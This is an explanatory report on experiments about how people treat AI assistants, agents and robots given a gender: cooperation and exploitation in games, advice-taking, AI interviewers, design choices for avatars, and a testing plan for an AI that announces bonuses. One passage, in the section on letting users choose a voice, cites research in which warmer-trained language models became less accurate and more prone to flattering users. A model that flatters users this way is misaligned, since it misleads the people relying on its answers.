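The table shows how often participants cooperated. The gap between female and male partners was 23 percentage points for humans and 15 for AI. By a rough calculation, the difference between these gaps has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance. Participants cooperated significantly less with female AI than with women (p = .038), but this was one of four comparisons and would not be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

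Participants also predicted each partner's move, so the researchers could distinguish exploitation (defecting while expecting cooperation) from distrust (defecting while expecting defection). Exploitation accounted for 48.6 percent of defections against female partners and 18.4 percent of defections against male partners. Distrust accounted for the rest.

These percentages are shares of defections, and people defected against female partners less often. They did so in 41.4 percent of rounds, so they exploited a female partner in 0.414 × 0.486, or about 20 percent, of all rounds. The same calculation for the other labels, with human and AI partners combined, gives these results:

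| Partner's label | Expected cooperation | Distrusted the partner | Exploited the partner | Exploited, among those who expected cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 73% | 21% | 20% | 28% |
| Male | 40% | 49% | 11% | 28% |
| Non-binary | 66% | 28% | 22% | 34% |
| No gender | 61% | 32% | 19% | 31% |

People who expected their partner to cooperate were equally likely to exploit female and male partners. Overall, people exploited female partners more often because they more often expected them to cooperate. This does not suggest that people were more willing to exploit a partner because it was female, although the pattern could differ for AI partners alone.

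People exploited AI more readily than humans. Exploitation made up 41.1 percent of defections against AI and 29.9 percent of those against humans, and it was most common with female AI. LMU's *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025) also reports that people exploited female AI more than women. The evidence on distrust is less clear. The paper's summary reports more distrust of male AI than of men, but its detailed results show the most distrust towards men, and LMU describes distrust of the two as comparable.

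The "non-binary" and "no gender" labels were the experiment's closest conditions to a neutral one, though both describe an identity instead of leaving gender out. People cooperated with the "non-binary" AI 47.5 percent of the time and the "no gender" AI 48.5 percent, almost exactly midway between the rates for the female and male AI. We would expect this if about half the participants imagined a woman and half a man.

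However, that explanation doesn't fit how often participants exploited non-binary partners. If they had responded with a mixture of their reactions to men and women that matched the observed level of cooperation, they would have exploited non-binary partners in about 16 percent of rounds, but they did so in 22 percent. Some participants were probably reacting to the non-binary label itself.

The researchers also wondered whether gender labels make people more cooperative towards AI in general. Participants cooperated with AI almost as often as with humans (47.8 and 50.7 percent, p = .105), whereas earlier studies had found a clear gap. Jurgis Karpus, one of the researchers, told Trinity College Dublin that human-like features can encourage cooperation but may also introduce gender bias. The experiment provides better evidence for the bias than for the increase in cooperation, because its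 main comparisons included no AI without a gender label.

### Taking advice

Whether people accept a partner's advice depends more on whether they think the partner is right than on whether they think it is kind. According to the sociological theory of status characteristics, people defer to members of groups they assume are more competent. As a result, women often have less influence in mixed-gender groups. *Humans vs. AI or Women vs. AI*, a paper presented in August 2026, reports two experiments on whether this also happens with AI.

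In the first experiment, participants made decisions with a human or AI partner presented as male or female. They accepted less influence from women than from men, but they accepted as much from female AI as from male AI or men. The second experiment varied the type of task and again found no gender gap for AI. Every partner was presented as male or female, so neither experiment shows how much influence people would accept from an AI of unspecified gender.

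The first experiment found a gap between men and women, so an insensitive task is unlikely to explain the lack of a gap between male and female AI. But this does not prove that gender matters less for AI, for the same reason as with the text and face experiments on AI managers. A smaller gap for AI may still exist. In the earlier experiment with synthetic speech, people took advice more often from the "male" voice, so a voice may influence people in a way that other male or female presentations do not.

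### Rejection by an AI interviewer

The experiments above mainly tested whether an AI's gender matters. Researchers in Munich and Lund tested whether it matters that the AI shares the user's gender or race (*Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026). They had 215 people from the UK, Germany and the United States interview for an imaginary customer support job. A photorealistic avatar asked four questions and responded to the answers in real time. The four avatars were a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. None looked gender-ambiguous, and the analysis left out the two participants who identified as non-binary.

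After interviews of about three minutes, every participant received the same rejection from the avatar that had interviewed them. They then rated how fair the procedure and outcome were, and whether their ethnicity or gender had influenced the decision.

People whose race differed from the avatar's were more likely to suspect bias. But people who matched the avatar on only race or only gender rated the decision as less fair than did those who matched on both or neither.

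This result is odd for theories of in-group preference, which say that people favour those who share their social category. If each shared characteristic helped, a full match should score highest, followed by a partial match and then no match. People with a partial match may expect some solidarity and be disappointed by the rejection, but that would not explain why people with a full match, who should expect even more solidarity, found the decision fairer.

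The design largely prevents any one avatar from skewing the comparison between groups. In the no-match group, for example, white women met the Black male avatar and Black men met the white female one, so each group should have included all four avatars in similar numbers. For the same reason, comparing the groups doesn't show whether people judge female interviewers more harshly than male ones.

Each group had between 51 and 57 people. When comparing the 111 people with a partial match to the other 104, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.38 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller one. A surprising pattern from a single experiment of this size needs to be replicated. An earlier study by Biswas and colleagues, which Lau and colleagues cite, used pre-recorded interviewers and found that the avatar's race and gender had no main effect on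 perceived fairness, but it did not test whether matches mattered.

In a summary of the results for the Technical University of Munich, Becker (2026) says that applicants trusted the avatars only until the rejection. Trust was high after the interview whether or not applicants matched the avatar, but the researchers did not measure it again after the rejection, so they can't show that it fell. No applicant got the job, so the experiment also can't show whether a partial match lowers fairness ratings only after bad news. HeyGen, the company whose avatars the researchers used, supported the study.

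### Stereotypes, in-groups and particular avatars

Bazazi and colleagues' game provides the best evidence of stereotyping. Players saw only a text label and an icon for each partner, so a friendlier face or a more natural voice can't explain the results. In-group preference can't explain them either, because men cooperated with female AI in 48 percent of rounds and with male AI in only 36 percent. Women also cooperated more with female AI (61 percent) than with male AI (44 percent).

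Participants also expected a much larger difference between men and women than there was in the experiment. Women cooperated in about 52 percent of rounds and men in about 45 percent, a difference of 7 points. Participants expected cooperation from 73 percent of female partners and 40 percent of male partners, a difference of 33 points.

However, the instructions may have strengthened this stereotype. Participants read that each bot had learned the game from humans and other bots, and had then identified with a gender based on that experience. They could reasonably have concluded that a bot's gender was related to how it played. Each participant also saw all the labels in turn, which made gender hard to ignore. The 15-point gap for AI is about 0.3 standard deviations, and it might shrink if people met a single agent whose gender nobody mentioned.

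If the splits in the pay experiment had a standard deviation of 1 franc, a gap of 42 centimes would be about 0.4 standard deviations. That would be at least as large as the cooperation gap, but the pay gap favours the male AI.

Stereotypes could still account for several of these results, because the choices depend on different beliefs. Cooperation depends on expecting a partner to be kind, a trait people associate with women. Following advice depends on believing the adviser is competent, and Perugia and Lisy's review found no clear effect of a robot's gender on perceived competence. So people could cooperate more with a female AI than a male one but follow their advice equally often.

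The pay gap is harder to explain this way. Someone who thinks Johanna is as competent as Johan and at least as kind has no obvious reason to pay it less for the same work. People may value work less when a woman seems to have done it, or expect a female assistant to help without a reward, which would fit UNESCO's worry about assistants with women's voices in servants' roles. They may also just have found Johan more convincing as a person.

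## Design choices for assistants and managers

Designers can try to keep gender stereotypes out of people's interactions with an AI at several points between the first gender cue and the user's behaviour. The table lists six options and the point at which each should take effect.

| Option | Link it targets | How it should work |
|---|---|---|
| No face, only text | Noticing a cue | The user has no picture to read a gender from |
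| Abstract icon | Noticing a cue | The picture has no human features |
| Ambiguous face | Assigning a gender | The cues conflict, so neither gender clearly prevails |
| Varied set of faces | Stereotype activation | No single gender becomes linked with the job |
| Face chosen by the user | None directly | The company no longer decides which gender does the job |
| Face that contradicts the stereotype | Stereotype activation and application | The user meets, say, a male carer and learns not to expect a woman |

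### Leaving out the human face

Abuse is a good reason not to give an assistant a human figure. *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026), an essay from the University of Technology Sydney, cites a 2023 experiment in which 18 percent of users' interactions with a female agent focused on sex, compared with 10 percent for a male agent and 2 percent for a robot without a gender.

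The robot may also have looked less human than the two agents, so its lack of gender may not explain the whole drop. This hardly matters to a company choosing an icon, because an icon removes both the gender and the human likeness. UTS also reports that the feminised chatbot of Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, received 95,000 sexually harassing messages in one year. The figure shows that the problem is large, but without the total number of messages or a male chatbot for comparison, it doesn't show how much of the harassment comes from the chatbot's gender.

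Even without a face, people infer gender from an assistant's wording and, if it speaks, from its pitch and resonance. An icon also needs a name and a colour, and either can suggest a man or a woman. None of the experiments described so far compared using an icon with using no picture, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of branding. When customers of the bank chatbot could pick any design, most picked an icon.

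The main drawback of a faceless assistant is that people may value it less. In the virtual-reality office, participants gave less money and less credit to the chatbot and the desk robot than to the human-looking avatars. Grassini and Guidi explain that many developers add heads, faces and limbs because they believe familiar social cues make a machine easier to deal with. That may be an advantage for a companion or a receptionist, but it is a weaker reason to add human features to software that answers questions about opening hours.

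### The dispute over neutral faces

Researchers who favour neutral or ambiguous designs reason that a machine can't reinforce a belief about women if nobody sees it as a woman. The best support is for ambiguous voices, which have led people to gender robots less. The support for ambiguous faces is poor, because most people who saw the bank chatbot's ambiguous face called it male or female.

Seaborn and Pennefather object to neutrality for a different reason. In a 2022 critical review summarised by Reina and colleagues, they argue that supposedly neutral agents often follow masculine norms or leave non-binary people out. The male default supports the first claim. If people call a plain grey humanoid male far more often than female, a company that removes eyelashes and long hair to make a robot neutral may end up with one that people see as male. According to Perugia and Lisy, the sociologist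 Søraa goes further, arguing that humanoid robots can't be genderless at all because designers and users both think about humans in gendered terms.

These objections apply much less to an icon than to a humanoid robot. People rated the least human-like grey robots as close to gender-neutral. The masculine norm is therefore mainly a risk for designers who keep a human shape and hope that removing the feminine details will make it neutral.

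Reina and colleagues would prefer designers to offer faces that express gender in many ways, with features that users can mix and customise. They suggest that neutrality may be "actually detrimental", but their non-binary participants rated the neutral faces about as low as the others. The experiment included no gender-diverse or customisable faces, so it can't show that such faces would have done better.

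Non-binary users also say they want something slightly different from neutrality. Danielescu and colleagues (2023) worked with non-binary and transgender people to create Sam, a synthetic voice that mixes masculine and feminine markers. Reina and colleagues describe a large follow-up study in which non-binary people were significantly more likely than cisgender people to prefer a non-binary voice. Other users may at first find such voices "strange" or "unintelligent", which Danielescu and colleagues attribute to culture rather than to the system's performance.

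Stolp-Smith and Williams (2024) interviewed transgender and non-binary people about robots. Many saw robot design as a chance to subvert gender norms, and they stressed fluidity, a choice of pronouns and inclusive language. Interviews can show what matters to people, but not how common a view is or whether the people who asked for such a robot would like it.

An icon avoids the subject of gender, while a voice like Sam's gives some users a machine that resembles them. A company that chooses such a voice should expect some other users to be uneasy, as listeners were when ambiguous voices narrated product descriptions. Neutral chatbots have a milder version of this problem. McDonnell and Baxter (2019), also cited by Reina and colleagues, warn that users may find them professional and unbiased but also impersonal.

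### Many faces, or the user's own choice

A varied set of faces keeps a company from always pairing a woman with the assistant's job. It does little for a user who meets only one of the faces, because that user still sees a woman or a man and may still apply a stereotype. Any benefit should build up across many encounters. Variety within each job matters, because having equal numbers of male and female avatars doesn't help if all the women take orders and all the men give financial advice.

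A random face has another drawback for managers. If employees do judge one gender more harshly, some will trust their manager less than their colleagues do simply because of the face they were given.

Letting users choose an assistant's gender may not solve the problem, even though the company no longer has to pick one. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) describe an AI facilitator for live and online events that their team had built and given a male voice. A faculty member asked whether organisers could have a female voice instead. Because the two versions would have behaved identically, Brennan and Cheong worried that a voice switch would become a "referendum on gender", in which organisers could choose only by which gender they preferred to hear in that role.

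They proposed making the second agent a separate character with its own personality, to give people another basis for choosing. But if designers make the female character warmer and more deferential, they build the stereotype into its behaviour. Brennan and Cheong also cite research in which training language models to be warmer made them less accurate and more likely to flatter, so a stereotypically warm female assistant could also be less useful.

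This case study from a design project includes no data on what users choose. Other findings suggest that many would choose according to stereotypes. Pinelli and colleagues' participants thought male chatbots suited stereotypically male requests, and among the bank chatbot's users, men preferred a female-looking one more strongly than women did. Choice could still make people more comfortable. In one experiment, both men and women felt more emotional trust in an AI of their own gender, and a single default could not match every user's gender.

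Men and women may also accept the same robot for different reasons. In a study by Forgas-Coll, Huertas-Garcia and colleagues (2023), a robot gave hints and encouragement to 219 visitors at a public fair as they worked on a puzzle. With the female-coded robot, usefulness and social influence best predicted whether both men and women wanted to use it. With the male-coded robot, the same two factors mattered for women. For men, usefulness and enjoyment mattered, and those who found the robot easy to use were less keen on it. These findings are correlations, and the experiment had no ungendered robot for comparison, so it doesn't show that giving the robot a gender increased acceptance.

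### Casting against the stereotype

A counter-stereotypical design gives an avatar or robot a recognizable gender and a job usually associated with another gender. The idea comes from research in which exposure to women leaders or to men who care for their families weakened stereotypes, at least for a short time. A male care robot or a female engineering tutor might do the same.

People may like a machine less if it doesn't fit gender stereotypes. Reina and colleagues cite an experiment in Singapore in which 198 people felt more comfortable with a security robot if it was masculine and with a cleaning robot if it was feminine. In another experiment, on AI assistants for banking, men felt more in control with a passive female assistant than with an assertive one, which made them more willing to use the passive one. Women showed no such effect.

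An experiment on home care found no such penalty. In it, 222 people with a long-term health condition or disability (107 men and 115 women) watched a video of the Pepper robot guiding a woman through her exercises. Only the robot's voice and the pronoun in the introduction differed between the male and female versions. Care is stereotypically women's work, so the male robot went against the stereotype. The robot's gender did not significantly affect whether people intended to use it (p = .334).

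Men even expected to feel more capable using the male robot than the female one, with average ratings of 3.63 and 3.21 out of 5. Women's averages were 3.65 for the male robot and 3.76 for the female one. The difference between men's and women's patterns was barely significant (p = .049, partial eta squared = .018), so it may not hold up in another sample. If it does, the reason may be that men prefer a robot of their own gender, not that the robot broke a stereotype.

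A robot can also argue against a stereotype. In *The Right (Wo)Man for the Job*, Galatolo, Melsión and colleagues (2022) ran an online experiment with about 350 people using Furhat, a robot with a projected face. Participants watched a male or female version of the robot introduce itself to two actors. The robot then objected to the idea that women are unsuited to science and technology, or that men are unsuited to childcare. One actor disagreed, and the robot gave reasons for its view.

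After the introduction, people found the male and female robots equally credible and likeable. After the argument, they found the female robot less credible than the male one when the topic was women in science, although the difference was borderline significant (p = .050). People also thought robots like the male one could have more impact on society (p = .011, partial eta squared = .019). Men found the male robot less credible than women did when it challenged the stereotype about men.

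A male robot might argue for equality more effectively, but only because people take men more seriously, which is one of the beliefs the robot is supposed to change. Galatolo and colleagues acknowledge this dilemma for designers but do not resolve it. They left out an ambiguous robot because an earlier study had found that ambiguous gender cues made Furhat seem more uncanny, so they did not test whether ambiguity would avoid the problem.

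### Why companies give machines a gender

The researchers Martin and Mason found that gender made people feel more attached to voice assistants and more interested in buying them, according to Stanford's business school. Participants said they would be less likely to buy a genderless voice assistant than a male or female one. Martin also warned that highlighting gender stereotypes probably reinforces men's greater power in society.

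Makers of AI companions have made different choices about gender. Tyagi, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank, lists Replika as female-presenting by default and Inflection AI's Pi as neutral in its branding. Replika offers friendship and romance, and a human figure is much of what its customers pay for.

The best commercial evidence comes from real calls about overdue credit card bills. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Bot Gender Matter*, analysed 5,136 calls that AI voicebots made to customers in China. Each customer received one call, within two days of missing a payment. A female voice raised the odds that the customer would promise to pay by 28.3 percent.

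The 28.3 percent increase is in the odds of a customer promising to pay, not the probability. About 52 percent of all customers promised to pay, and three quarters of them had heard a female voice. If we ignore the other variables in the model, the increase corresponds to about 54 percent of customers promising to pay after hearing a female voice and 48 percent after hearing a male one. The estimate is also imprecise. The coefficient was 0.249 with a standard error of 0.094, so the increase in odds could plausibly be from about 7 to 54 percent.

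The advantage depended on the customer and the day. In a more detailed model, we can add up the coefficients for an uncooperative man who gets a call on a weekday:

−0.327 + 0.448 + 0.364 + 0.503 = 0.988

A female voice therefore multiplied his odds of promising to pay by e^0.988, or about 2.7. For a cooperative woman at the weekend, only the first coefficient applies, and it multiplies her odds by about 0.7, which could easily be due to chance. Four fifths of the customers were men, so the average result mostly reflects how men respond.

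Guo and colleagues attribute the effect to warmth. Customers interrupted the female voices less and used fewer negative words with them, and these differences accounted for part of the increase in promises. But designers chose the voices rather than assigning them at random, and some business units tried out different voices early on. The analysis compared calls within the same unit, where the script stayed the same, and controlled for the week of the call and, in a further check, for pitch and other acoustic features. These steps make other explanations less likely but don't rule them out. The study also had only 20 combinations of business unit and voice, so a few unusually pleasant female voices could have affected the result.

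The data included promises to pay but not repayments. The companies also did not use an ambiguous voice, so a gentler script or a neutral voice might have worked just as well.

Guo and colleagues advise companies to use female voicebots for tense calls, and say their results dispel the "myth" that a preference for female bots is only an industry bias. They explain the effect by customers' expectation that women are kind. If that is right, companies profit from the stereotype that UNESCO wanted them to stop using, and UNESCO's objection can still be right even if the gain is real.

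### Do gendered machines change how people treat each other?

Critics of feminised assistants and supporters of counter-stereotypical robots both assume that people apply what they learn from a machine to women and men. UTS raises the concern that abuse of female chatbots could spill over into social relationships, but cites no measurement of such spillover. In the experiments that have looked for any such effect, participants had a single short exposure and answered questions immediately afterwards.

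Galatolo and colleagues measured gender bias before and after people watched their video and found no significant change, whichever robot it showed. One question, about whether it was important to encourage women into science or men into childcare, left little room for improvement because average answers were already within half a point of the least biased end of a five-point scale. Winkle and colleagues (2021) earlier found that some biases fell among teenagers who watched a female robot respond to sexist remarks. Teenagers may be easier to influence than adults, or the earlier result may have been due to chance.

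After the care-robot experiment, participants said whether they would prefer a woman, a man or someone of any gender as their own human carer. Men who had seen the male robot were less likely to choose a woman (p = .044). Women's answers did not change significantly. The choice was hypothetical, and the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study.

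The same participants also judged which jobs and traits were typical of men or women. They gave fewer stereotypical answers about traditionally male jobs after seeing the male robot (p = .014). The published text also describes less stereotyping on the full list after the male robot, but this contradicts its reported averages. Higher scores meant more stereotypical answers, and people scored −1.24 after the male robot and −2.08 after the female one. That difference was not significant (p = .060), so the full list gives no good evidence of a change in either direction.

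In another experiment, researchers varied an AI's gender and how much it flattered its users. Neither factor affected how strongly people endorsed gender stereotypes, although an obliging female AI is the combination critics worry about.

A slow effect is still possible, since giving orders to a female voice every day for ten years is very different from watching a four-minute video. But a company that chooses a male care robot to change society is relying on a plausible idea with very little evidence, and so is a critic who says female assistants have already made people treat women worse.

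### An AI that announces bonuses

Suppose a company uses software to calculate annual bonuses and wants an AI to tell each employee the result. The news will disappoint many of them, and the AI has more authority than a shopping assistant. A friendly human face would help little here, since employees don't need to bond with the system that calculates their pay.

It would be odd to let users choose a manager's face, and a varied set of faces would expose colleagues to different reactions for no good reason. A female face would contradict the stereotype of a male boss, but experiments on AI managers have had conflicting results on whether people would punish or reward that. People would mostly see an ambiguous face as male or female.

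The company should therefore use text with an abstract icon and a name that describes the function, such as "Bonus Review". The message should refer to the AI as "the system", explain how it reached the decision, and name a person the employee can appeal to. It should also say how the company checked the system's accuracy, because people may rely less on stereotypes when they have clear information about competence.

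One result counts against leaving an AI's gender unspecified. In Cui and Yasseri's experiment, women who missed out on an award rated an AI of unspecified gender 2.27 points lower on fairness than a male AI. This is a weak reason to call a system "he", because the groups were small and the larger text experiment found no advantage for a male manager. A company that used a male label to make bad news more acceptable would also be exploiting the bias it is trying to avoid.

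Before launch, the company needs to know which gender people see in the announcement and whether seeing one would matter. It should test these questions on separate groups, because a disappointing result could change how people perceive the AI, and being asked about gender could change how they rate it.

1. Show 400 people the announcement with the bonus decision left blank. Include enough non-binary people to look at their answers separately.
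2. Ask them to describe the sender in their own words, and record any "he" or "she".
3. Ask how masculine and how feminine the sender seemed, on separate scales from 0 to 10, and whether they had thought about its gender before the question.
4. Give a new group a short paid task, followed by a bonus decision from the same system. Randomly give the system its functional name, a man's name or a woman's name.
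5. Ask this group how fair the decision was, and record how many people appeal.

The company should publish the whole spread of answers from the first group and not just the averages. Suppose 60 of the 400 people see a man and rate the sender 8 for masculinity and 2 for femininity. Another 20 see a woman and do the reverse, and the remaining 320 give 2 on both scales. The averages are then

masculinity: (60 × 8 + 20 × 2 + 320 × 2) / 400 = 2.9

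femininity: (60 × 2 + 20 × 8 + 320 × 2) / 400 = 2.3

One person in five saw a gender in the design, and three quarters of those people saw a man. The design still looks neutral from the two averages, because both are low and close together.

The company should decide in advance what percentage of people it will accept seeing a gender in the design. If the limit is 25 percent, a result of 20 percent passes with 400 people, because the margin of error is about 4 points. With 30 people the margin would be about 14 points, and the same result would be inconclusive. The limit is a matter of judgement, but a stricter one makes sense if the named versions turn out to affect fairness ratings.

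The second part of the test needs more people. If fairness ratings vary as much as they did in Cui and Yasseri's experiment, the company needs to show each name to about 500 people who didn't get a bonus to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a half-point difference. Because the names are assigned at random, a gap between the ratings for the man's and the woman's name would show that perceived gender matters for this announcement.

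If a language model writes the messages, the company should test the model too. Brennan and Cheong suggest changing only a gender cue in an AI's instructions and checking whether its behaviour shifts. The company could tell the model that it is a man, a woman or neither, give it the same hundred bonus decisions each time, and compare how blunt or apologetic the messages are. Using a fixed template instead would avoid the problem and keep the wording from changing when the company updates the model.
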